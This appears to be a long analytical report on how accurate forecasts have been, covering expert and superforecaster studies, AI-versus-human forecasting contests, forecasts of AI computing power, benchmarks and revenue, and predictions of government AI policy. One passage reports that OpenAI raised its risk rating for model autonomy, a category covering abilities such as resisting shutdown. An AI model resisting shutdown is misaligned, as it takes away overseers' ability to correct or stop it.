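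Bueno de Mesquita explained the poor showing by noting that his model assumes the parties may threaten one another, while EU governments mostly cooperate. They also meet constantly, so one can give way on fishing in return for help on farm subsidies, and a model that treats each issue separately leaves out such trades. Bueno de Mesquita (2004), in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, also questioned whether the researchers had defined the variables in ways that suited some theories better than others. His new model beat the rivals in most tests on the same EU data, but he designed it after the results were known, so its success is much less impressive than a correct forecast would have been.

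### Experts on world politics

The best-known evidence for pessimism is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Between 1984 and 2003 he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave each answer a one-third chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time.

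Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, accepts the finding but thinks it should not have surprised anyone, since experts train to accumulate facts, not to turn them into predictions. The finding is also weaker evidence about institutions than people often assume, because many of the questions were about economic growth, deficits and other aggregate quantities, and many concerned outcomes several years away.

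Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. He and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began funding in 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years of the tournament. The same people tended to do well throughout, so the best scores were not just luck. Open-mindedness, political knowledge and cognitive ability helped, as did training in probability and working in teams. Participants were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points. The project called its most accurate participants superforecasters.

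These volunteers did much better than the experts in the earlier study partly because their questions were easier. Most of the questions were about events within the next year, the volunteers could revise their forecasts as news came in, and the organisers screened out vague questions.

People who forecast for a living can do well too. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made in real reports for officials over about six years. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Their probabilities matched the outcomes closely, and where they were off, they were underconfident.

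This is the strongest evidence against the view that nobody can forecast what governments will do, but a person with no expertise might have made the same forecasts that Mandel gave as examples in the magazine *Policy Options*. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Another gave a 9 in 10 chance that distrust would keep two groups from forming a stronger alliance. Both are forecasts that things will stay much as they are.

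A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no sign that easy topics explained the results. The key judgements at the head of a report, for instance, were just as good as the other forecasts. *Policy Options* notes that senior analysts were also better than junior ones at picking out what would happen, and experience would not matter much if every question were trivial. But the researchers could score only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts in the follow-up, because the other 44% used words that they could not convert into probabilities. Analysts may well have been vaguest where they were least sure.

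### AI systems and superforecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two sets of questions. Dataset questions come from templates applied to economic, financial and other series, for example whether a share price will be higher on a given date. Market questions come from prediction websites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of events. As Epoch AI explains, scores run from 0 to 100% after an adjustment for difficulty, and an uninformed guess gets 50%. The underlying formula is:

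score = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In October 2025 the superforecasters were still clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May 2026. By July a system from Cassi AI had become the first to pass the superforecasters' median on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

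The superforecasters seem to have been better at forecasting events than numbers, contrary to the usual belief. *The copier line*, an analysis of data from August 2026, gives them 75.6 on market questions, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.06. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* put their overall score at 69.3. The overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset scores, so this implies only about 63 on dataset questions. But the market questions may have been easier. Many events on prediction websites are long shots, whereas a question about whether a share price will rise is close to a coin toss by design. Forecasters can also look up the current odds on a market question.

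This last point also affects the AI scores. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found that general-purpose models improved very little on the published odds, while superforecasters improved on them much more in the one human round available. A system that copies the odds is still useful for a question people are already betting on, but it would have nothing to copy for a decision nobody else has tried to forecast.

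The human data in this comparison are limited. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, and only 57 of their market questions have been settled, compared with 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argues that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually beat a fixed human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

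*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a contest in which people and AI systems answered the same questions. Ten professional forecasters at the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

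None of these contests tests forecasts of institutional decisions separately. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the market questions mix elections and government actions with matters such as commodity prices and war casualties. The contests also don't show whether AI systems can handle conditional questions. Alexander (2026) lists this as an open problem in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and gives the example of how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. How a government would respond to a development that may never happen is also a conditional question, and nobody can score the answer if the development doesn't happen.

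### When past decisions are a guide

Wright (2002), in *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing and Forecasting Ability*, gives a general account of when expertise helps. He describes a review of 20 studies of expert judgement, in which experts did well in six, badly in nine, and neither well nor badly in five. They did well in fields such as weather forecasting, bridge and horse racing. Experts seem to need questions from within their own work and a task that people can learn, which usually means many similar cases with prompt results. A trader who follows the Fed gets eight results a year, whereas someone advising on hostile takeovers may see a handful in a career, each with different people and different law.

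A long record of past cases helps only if those cases resemble the new one. The 2002 model of the Supreme Court used a separate decision tree for each of the nine justices, who had sat together since 1994, so a single retirement would have left it without a tree for the new justice. Forecasters also need real cases to draw on. When Green and Armstrong asked students to imagine 100 similar conflicts and estimate how many would end each way, those students forecast no better than students who picked the most likely outcome.

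A published rule or goal is similarly limited as a guide, because the forecaster still needs to know the facts the institution will apply it to. This is one reason the Fed was easier to predict just before a meeting than a year ahead.

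## Artificial intelligence: trends in computing and the response of governments

Courts and central banks leave long records for forecasters to study. Governments have been making decisions about advanced AI for only a few years, and the technology has often changed considerably between decisions. But people have been publishing AI forecasts with deadlines since at least 2018, and enough of those deadlines have passed to compare forecasts of computing power, test scores, company revenue and government action.

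One of the most detailed AI forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. It describes how AI companies might automate their own research and build systems far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the scenario's numerical predictions by pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published and reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

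The group averaged the results within each category and then across categories, and found that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The group prefers the 65% figure because it thinks the main uncertainty is what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the gap between 65% and 84% shows that one overall score can hide large differences between kinds of forecast.

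### Computing power

Researchers measure the world's AI computing power by the number of H100 chips that could do the same work. The H100, made by Nvidia, led the market in 2023. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold.

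A forecaster who extended the 2023 growth rate for two more years would have expected quarterly additions to grow 36-fold. At 2.5-fold a year, they would have grown just over sixfold, so the forecast would have been almost six times too high.

A longer record helps, but the forecaster still has to choose its starting year. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Its estimate for all the major chip designers was 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Over three years, the lower rate produces 12-fold growth and the higher one 36-fold.

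The latest figures may also mislead. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI says it could reflect a lull between generations of chips. A new generation can change the figures quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

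For *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) forecast the world's total computing power by estimating chip efficiency and production separately, rather than simply extending a trend. *Compute Forecast* estimated that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as many, which together give growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Dean based the production figure on the two bottlenecks, memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor. Suppliers of both expected to expand about 1.6-fold a year.

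Dean put the world total at 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and forecast 18 million a year later. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total for the end of 2025 at more than 15 million, so the forecast was at most 20% too high. Dean expected the total to roughly double during 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which implies that it was nearer 5 million than 8.5 million at the end of 2024. The two counts don't cover exactly the same chips, which may explain some of the difference. Apart from that, Dean's starting figure was too high and the growth forecast was too low, and these errors partly offset each other, as errors did in the 1963 forecast of American energy use.

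How companies would use the chips was harder to predict. AI Futures Project thinks the largest training run may have fallen behind its forecast. Its best guess is that no leading company trained a model in 2025 with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, which came out that February. It is very unsure of this because companies reveal little about their training runs.

### Test scores

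For several years, forecasters expected AI systems to improve more slowly than they did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the actual scores were at the far upper end of the ranges they thought possible. Superforecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind made the least accurate predictions. The crowd on Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

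A larger study found the same bias. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

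| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The energy modellers who underestimated solar power made the opposite mistake, so expecting faster progress would not have corrected all these forecasts.

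Across all 38 questions, the specialists were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat "the trend continues".

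This result depends on the mix of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on both, but a forecast of "no change" would have been very inaccurate for test scores. The tournament's overall ranking is therefore weak evidence of which method is best for forecasting AI.

By 2025 some forecasters had become much more accurate about test scores. Around the start of that year, 421 people took part in a survey by the website AI Digest, predicting how AI would develop by December. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The table covers the five tests and shows each forecast's skill relative to a baseline that assumes no change from the best score at the time. Scores from OpenAI's o3 model, announced shortly before the survey, count toward that baseline.

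| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Over 0.99 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Over 0.99 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.93 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.82 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.40 |

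The survey respondents forecast only a year ahead, whereas the tournament's participants forecast nearly three years ahead. The respondents were also unusually interested in fast AI progress. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and on the social network X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But that half forecast no better than those who expected it later. The five tests are also not independent evidence, because they used largely the same models.

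The largest error, on Cybench, came partly from a wrong guess about whether AI companies would publish high scores. Many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to do so, because a high score suggests that a model could help with cyberattacks. The question therefore required respondents to forecast what companies would choose to reveal as well as how well models would score.

SWE-bench Verified was the only test on which progress was slower than forecasters expected. *AI 2027* had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The survey's respondents had reasoned that companies were working hard on this test and that scores tend to climb fast once they start to rise. Epoch AI found both arguments sound and could not fully explain why the scores rose less than predicted.

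*AI 2027* also used a measure from the research group METR: the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at least 80% of the time. AI Futures Project reports that progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with what its model implied in April 2025, and 0.66 times when compared with the graph it published, which contained an error. The first figure is a better test of the model, but the second is a fairer score for the published forecast because readers in 2025 saw only the graph.

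### Revenue and public concern

The survey's respondents did worse when they forecast the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave the combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but by that December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so the correct starting figure would have removed less than a quarter of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

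*AI 2027* was more accurate on revenue. It forecast $18 billion for its fictional leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation, however, was well behind the scenario's schedule, so an accurate revenue forecast does not ensure an accurate forecast of when investors will value a company accordingly.

Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Only 0.625% did, up from about 0.4% in 2024. The forecast was 1.4 percentage points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been about 0.2 points too low, so its skill against that baseline was about −30 at best. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.625% is about six, so the exact figure depends heavily on chance, but 2% would have been 20 people. The people who were most accurate about the technology badly misjudged the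 public's reaction to it. Respondents who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

### A company's ratings of its own models

The survey also included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. In 2023 the company had published a framework with four levels (low, medium, high and critical) for each of four kinds of risk. A rating depends on both what the models can do and how the company applies its own rules, so these questions combined a forecast of technical progress with a forecast of an institution's response.

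Respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy (which covers abilities such as resisting shutdown), and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much about anyone's skill.

The weapons forecast failed mainly because respondents did not expect a model to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Some also expected OpenAI to be slow to admit that its models had become more dangerous.

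Nobody can score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. An organisation can abolish the thing that a forecast was about, whereas a population can still be counted even if it turns out larger or smaller than expected.

### The State of AI Report's record by topic

An annual review of the field led by the investor Nathan Benaich provides a longer series of forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which are graded as hits, partials or misses in the following edition. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half.

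The report has also broken down its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 by topic. The table shows four of the nine topics.

| Topic | Predictions | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

The category labels are misleading, so the hardware score is not strong evidence against the expectation that physical things are more predictable than governments. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the wording of every prediction. The eight on hardware are mostly about deals and market positions, such as whether Nvidia would complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, or whether the equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion. None is about a quantity of chips or computing power.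 One of the geopolitics predictions is that a laboratory in China would make a research breakthrough, which is not a government decision.

Sorting the predictions by who had to act gives a more useful comparison. About 11 of the 69 depended mainly on a government, a regulator or an international body. Two of these were hits, five were partials and four were misses, for a score of 41%. The other 58 scored 60%. This fits the usual belief that institutions are harder to predict, but 11 predictions are too few to establish it, and the score depends on how borderline cases are classified. For example, regulators played a large part in stopping Nvidia's purchase of Arm, and moving that correct prediction into the government group raises the group's score to 46%.

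Two forecasts about governments were correct. The first was that American or British competition authorities would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. The second was that global rules on AI would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments, which is close to a forecast of no change.

The report grades its own predictions, sometimes generously. It counted as a hit its forecast that a leading language model would learn from ten times as much data as an earlier model called Chinchilla, although GPT-4 reportedly used about 13 trillion units of text against Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, or 9.3 times as much. The report says its predictions are never reworded, but the scorecard notes that a later edition broadened one about a company acquiring a chip business to "acquires or builds". If that prediction had been scored as a miss, the hardware score would have been 31%.

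Many of the failed forecasts got the direction of events right but the date wrong. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It did not, but by 2022 American export controls centred on chips. The authors accept that missing a one-year deadline should count against a forecast, even if it later comes true. They also point out that predicting that nothing unusual would happen would have scored well, so their hit rate can't be compared with a coin toss.

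Some predictions depended on several institutions acting in turn. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order that December, but according to the report, it told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court instead of trying to nullify them directly. The Supreme Court had not ruled by the time of grading, and the report marked the prediction as partial.

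### Probabilities for government action

Forecasting websites give a probability for each event, which the State of AI Report does not. The four questions in the table come from Metaculus (*Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act*, 2023), Good Judgment Open (2023), Beck, Aldred and Morrison (*Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, 2023) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (*Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*). The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and foundation models are large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT.

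| Event | Last forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament agrees its position on the AI Act by 16 June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.14 |
| EU publishes the final AI Act before 25 May 2024 | 16% | No | 0.03 |
| AI Act regulates foundation models | 99% | Yes | 0.00 |
| US enacts a federal law regulating AI before 2026 | 1% | No | 0.00 |

The average score is about 0.04, which is excellent, but it is based on the last forecasts before each question closed, when much of the uncertainty had gone. The question about the European Parliament opened only 13 days before its deadline. *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021) asked for a date, and the crowd's answer of 30 May 2024 was nine days after the law passed. That question opened in December 2021, but the crowd could revise its answer until the EU passed the law, so its accuracy is less remarkable than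 the opening date suggests.

Forecasts of quantities on the same kind of website were not always as good. One question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site asked about a share of the contributions to widely used AI software projects. The crowd gave 20% to the correct range and scored 0.91 on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better. Giving each of the four ranges 25% would have scored 0.75. The crowd gave 84% to the correct range on a different question, about how many scientific papers on AI the EU would produce (RAND Forecasting Initiative (2022)).

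The forecasts for 2026 are harder to grade because the US government acted in ways the questions did not cover. In mid-2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance of such a statute or order during the year, with 820 participants. Under the test in Mantic's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, the law or executive order must impose at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI.

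On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary, so they do not seem to meet the test. If no other action meets it before January, the forecast will score 0.04. Yet anyone who read the 21% forecast as the chance that Washington would do anything significant about AI safety in 2026 would have been badly misled. The Inevitable Policy Response had the opposite problem, since its specific forecasts failed but it claimed success for a broad thesis.

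Metaculus also has a question on whether the US will make safety checks for AI models compulsory before 20 January 2029. The crowd's estimate was 35% in August 2025 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025), and the deadline is still two years away.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that asked specialists when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median specialist gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government took a related step by suspending all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

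The June order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The difference between a ban on release and a later restriction on users matters to a company planning a launch, but less to a foreign business that lost access. Some of the specialists had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it. The order fits that argument quite well, though the question left no way to credit them for it.

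### The Pentagon and Anthropic

*AI 2027* also described how the US government would deal with AI companies, but did not assign probabilities. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares those passages with actual events and finds an "unnerving" number of parallels. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the scenario's timelines, though it expected slower progress than the other contributors.

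In the scenario, the Defense Department expands its contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026. The Pentagon had already signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. The government in the scenario also threatens to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry. In reality, the Pentagon made that threat against Anthropic.

The scenario did not include the most important decision. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for companies with links to foreign adversaries, after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. FutureSearch compares this with a passage set in May 2027, in which people sympathetic to AI safety lose their influence or their jobs. But that passage is about individuals inside a company that works closely with the government, whereas the government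 tried to exclude all of Anthropic from federal work. The political motive may be similar, but the scenario would have given an investor in Anthropic little warning.

The courts then made the outcome harder to predict. A federal judge blocked the designation in the spring. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a court in California found one version of the designation unconstitutional in August, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. A forecaster would have needed to predict the dispute, the measure the Pentagon chose and the rulings of several judges.

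FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure a story's accuracy, because it can't count how many details were right or how close they were. Readers also tend to notice the parallels more than the passages that match nothing. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) is easier to test because it forecast that the US government would start a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. The government has since become much more involved with AI companies but has not started such a project, and the forecast remains open.

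### The EU's timetable

The EU's AI Act seemed to give forecasters a firmer basis for predictions because the law itself set a date. It required companies to meet its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026. In 2024, the State of AI Report predicted that the EU would apply the Act more softly than people expected because lawmakers would worry that they had gone too far. A year later, the report rated this prediction partly correct because the European Commission was phasing in some duties and relying first on a voluntary code.

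On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* called the amendments "likely to be adopted" because they changed only the timing of companies' duties. The forecast was correct, though the firm gave no numerical probability. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the EU moved the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The same amendments also made the Act stricter in part by banning some further uses of AI.

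The delay was uncertain until shortly before the original deadline. Talks between the Parliament, the Commission and the member states ended without agreement on 28 April 2026. On 30 June, Angene (2026) warned in *The Digital AI Omnibus* that the old date would stand unless the EU formally adopted the change before 2 August, and advised companies that use AI in employment to keep preparing. This was sensible even for companies that thought the delay was very likely, because they would have had only about a month to comply if the EU had not adopted it.

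## What separates the accurate forecasts from the inaccurate ones

Quantities are not always easier to forecast than the actions of institutions. The UN forecast the world population of 2000 to within 4%, 42 years ahead, but a US government forecast of American energy use in the same year was 95% too high. In 2022 traders correctly predicted seven interest-rate increases in a row the day before each one, while the EU wrote a date for its AI rules into law and then moved it.

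The table compares thirteen forecasts by features that might explain how they turned out. Inertia is how much of the outcome already existed or was under way when the forecasters made the forecast. A law is stable if the same causes kept producing the same effects until the forecast date.

| Forecast | Deciders | Inertia | Stable law? | Horizon | Reacts to forecast? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
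| Warming for given emissions | None | High | Yes | Decades | No | Good |
| Emissions and other forcing | Billions of people, all governments | Medium | No | Decades | Yes | Mixed |
| World population in 2000 | Billions of people | High | Yes, mostly | Up to 42 years | Hardly | Good |
| Births in China after 2015 | Millions of couples | Low | No | 1–5 years | Hardly | Poor |
| US energy use in 2000 | Millions of households and firms | Medium | No | 21–37 years | A little | Poor |
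| World solar capacity in 2024 | Many firms and governments | Low | Partly | 14 years | A little | Poor |
| US Covid deaths | Millions of people | High | Yes | 1–4 weeks | Hardly | Good |
| World AI computing power in 2025 | Dozens of firms | Medium | Partly | Under a year | Hardly | Mixed |
| US Supreme Court rulings | Nine justices | Low | Yes, mostly | Months | Hardly | Mixed |
| US interest rate, next meeting | One committee | High | Yes | 1 day | Yes, which helps | Good |
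| US interest rate, next year | One committee | Low | Yes | 1 year | Yes | Mixed |
| US carbon price by 2025 | President and Congress | High | No | 4 years | Hardly | Poor |
| End of coal plant construction in China | Central and provincial governments, power companies | High | No | 4–5 years | Hardly | Poor |

Inertia and the stability of the law each predict which of these thirteen forecasts were accurate better than the division into physical and social forecasts does. Someone who expected good results where inertia was high, mixed results where it was medium and poor results where it was low would have been right about eight. The same rule applied to the stability of the law would have been right about nine. Someone who expected a good result for the one physical forecast and poor results for the other twelve would have been right about six.

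These counts are rough. Thirteen hand-picked forecasts are a small sample, and a rule with three levels can fit them more easily than a rule with two. Anyone who fills in the table also knows how the forecasts turned out. This matters most when judging whether a law was stable, because the usual evidence that it wasn't is the failure of a forecast based on it. In 1970, for example, few energy analysts would have answered "no" in the column for stability.

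How many people's decisions shape an outcome and how far ahead the forecast looks explain less of the difference in accuracy on their own. Billions of people determine both emissions and population, yet forecasts of the two differed in accuracy. Chinese officials failed at a forecast only a few years ahead, although demographers had succeeded at a similar task over decades.

The last two rows combine high inertia with poor results because in both cases the Inevitable Policy Response predicted a change that did not happen. High inertia improves accuracy only when forecasters take it into account.

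### Averages of people who move together

A total over many people should be easier to forecast than one person's behaviour, because individual surprises cancel out. How well they cancel depends on whether people tend to surprise the forecaster in the same direction. Let σ be the standard deviation (the typical size) of one person's surprise, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's surprises, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. For n people,

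variance of the average = σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The formula comes from adding σ² for each of the n people and ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people, then dividing the total by n². The table gives the typical error in the average when σ is 1.

| Number of people | Error if ρ = 0 | Error if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
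| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.05 between people is too weak to notice by watching two of them. Yet it makes the error in an average over 10,000 people 22 times as large as it would be if they were independent, so the average is no more accurate than one over 20 independent people. Adding more people barely helps, because the error can never fall below σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation for one person and ρ is the correlation.

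The oil shocks gave every American household and firm a reason to save fuel at the same time, so errors in forecasting their individual energy use tended not to cancel out. Most Chinese couples likewise decided against a second child in the same few years. Errors in population forecasts for different countries cancel better, though not completely.

The formula also applies to averaging forecasts from different sources. Taking the median of many forecasts worked well for Covid deaths because the modelling teams made different mistakes. It would have helped little with the energy forecasts of the 1970s, since nearly all the analysts made the same mistake.

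Institutional responses can also be forecast as an aggregate quantity if there are enough of them. The US Supreme Court reverses about two-thirds of the decisions it reviews. If its rulings were independent, the share it reversed in a term of 68 cases would typically be within √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 68), or about 6 percentage points, of that long-run rate. A forecaster could therefore predict the share for a term quite well without knowing how the Court would rule in any one case.

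### Chains of decisions

Forecasts of what institutions will do often require several things to happen in turn, as the forecast of a US carbon price did. Suppose a new law needs a government to propose it, two chambers of parliament to pass it, the courts to uphold it and a regulator to enforce it by a certain date. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

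0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

For a chain of five steps to have an 80% chance, each step would need a chance of about 96%. The steps are often correlated, because a government that wins the first vote will usually win the second. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 65% chance. So a forecaster shouldn't multiply the steps' separate chances as if they were unrelated, but even when the steps are closely linked, the full sequence is less likely than the first step alone.

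A forecast of a total is less likely to fail because many different sequences of events can produce the same total. When gas displaced coal in American power stations, the forecast of total energy use lost much less accuracy than the forecast of coal use.

John Robinson, a professor at the University of British Columbia, questioned the reasoning about chains in May 2006, when he reviewed a draft of *Global-Change Scenarios*, the US government's report on climate scenarios. He asked whether a more complex story is really less plausible, and suggested that added detail might make a scenario more plausible. In a published reply, Ted Parson and his seven co-authors said that any added detail must make a scenario less likely unless the detail is certain to follow from the rest. For example, high economic growth together with rapid innovation must be less probable than either alone. They attributed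 the opposite impression to a cognitive bias.

Parson's team was right about probability. But Robinson also pointed out that a simple scenario might turn out less likely than the complex one once someone fills it in to the same level of detail. The authors accepted that the more detailed of two different scenarios need not be the less likely. A story such as *AI 2027* could therefore be more probable than any rival story of the same length and still have almost no chance of happening exactly as written.

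### Constant structure

Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the review of old American energy forecasts, has developed its pessimism into a general theory, partly with Irene Scher. Koomey (2016), in *My webinar for DOE + EPA today*, argues that a prediction can be accurate only if the system's structure is consistent across places and over time, and if there are no surprises. Physical systems can meet the first condition, but he thinks virtually no economic system meets either.

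Scher and Koomey used soybean oil as their example. An early official forecast of soy-based biodiesel prices assumed a simple relationship between demand for the oil and its price. That relationship explained little of the later swings in oilseed prices, which Scher and Koomey attributed to structural change and new trading behaviour.

The 2016 version of the theory allows for "few exceptions". In 2013, Koomey went further in *Moving beyond benefit-cost analysis of climate change*, writing that companies know accurate forecasting of economic and social systems is impossible. He recommended that governments, like companies, set a goal, try many ways of reaching it and adjust as they learn.

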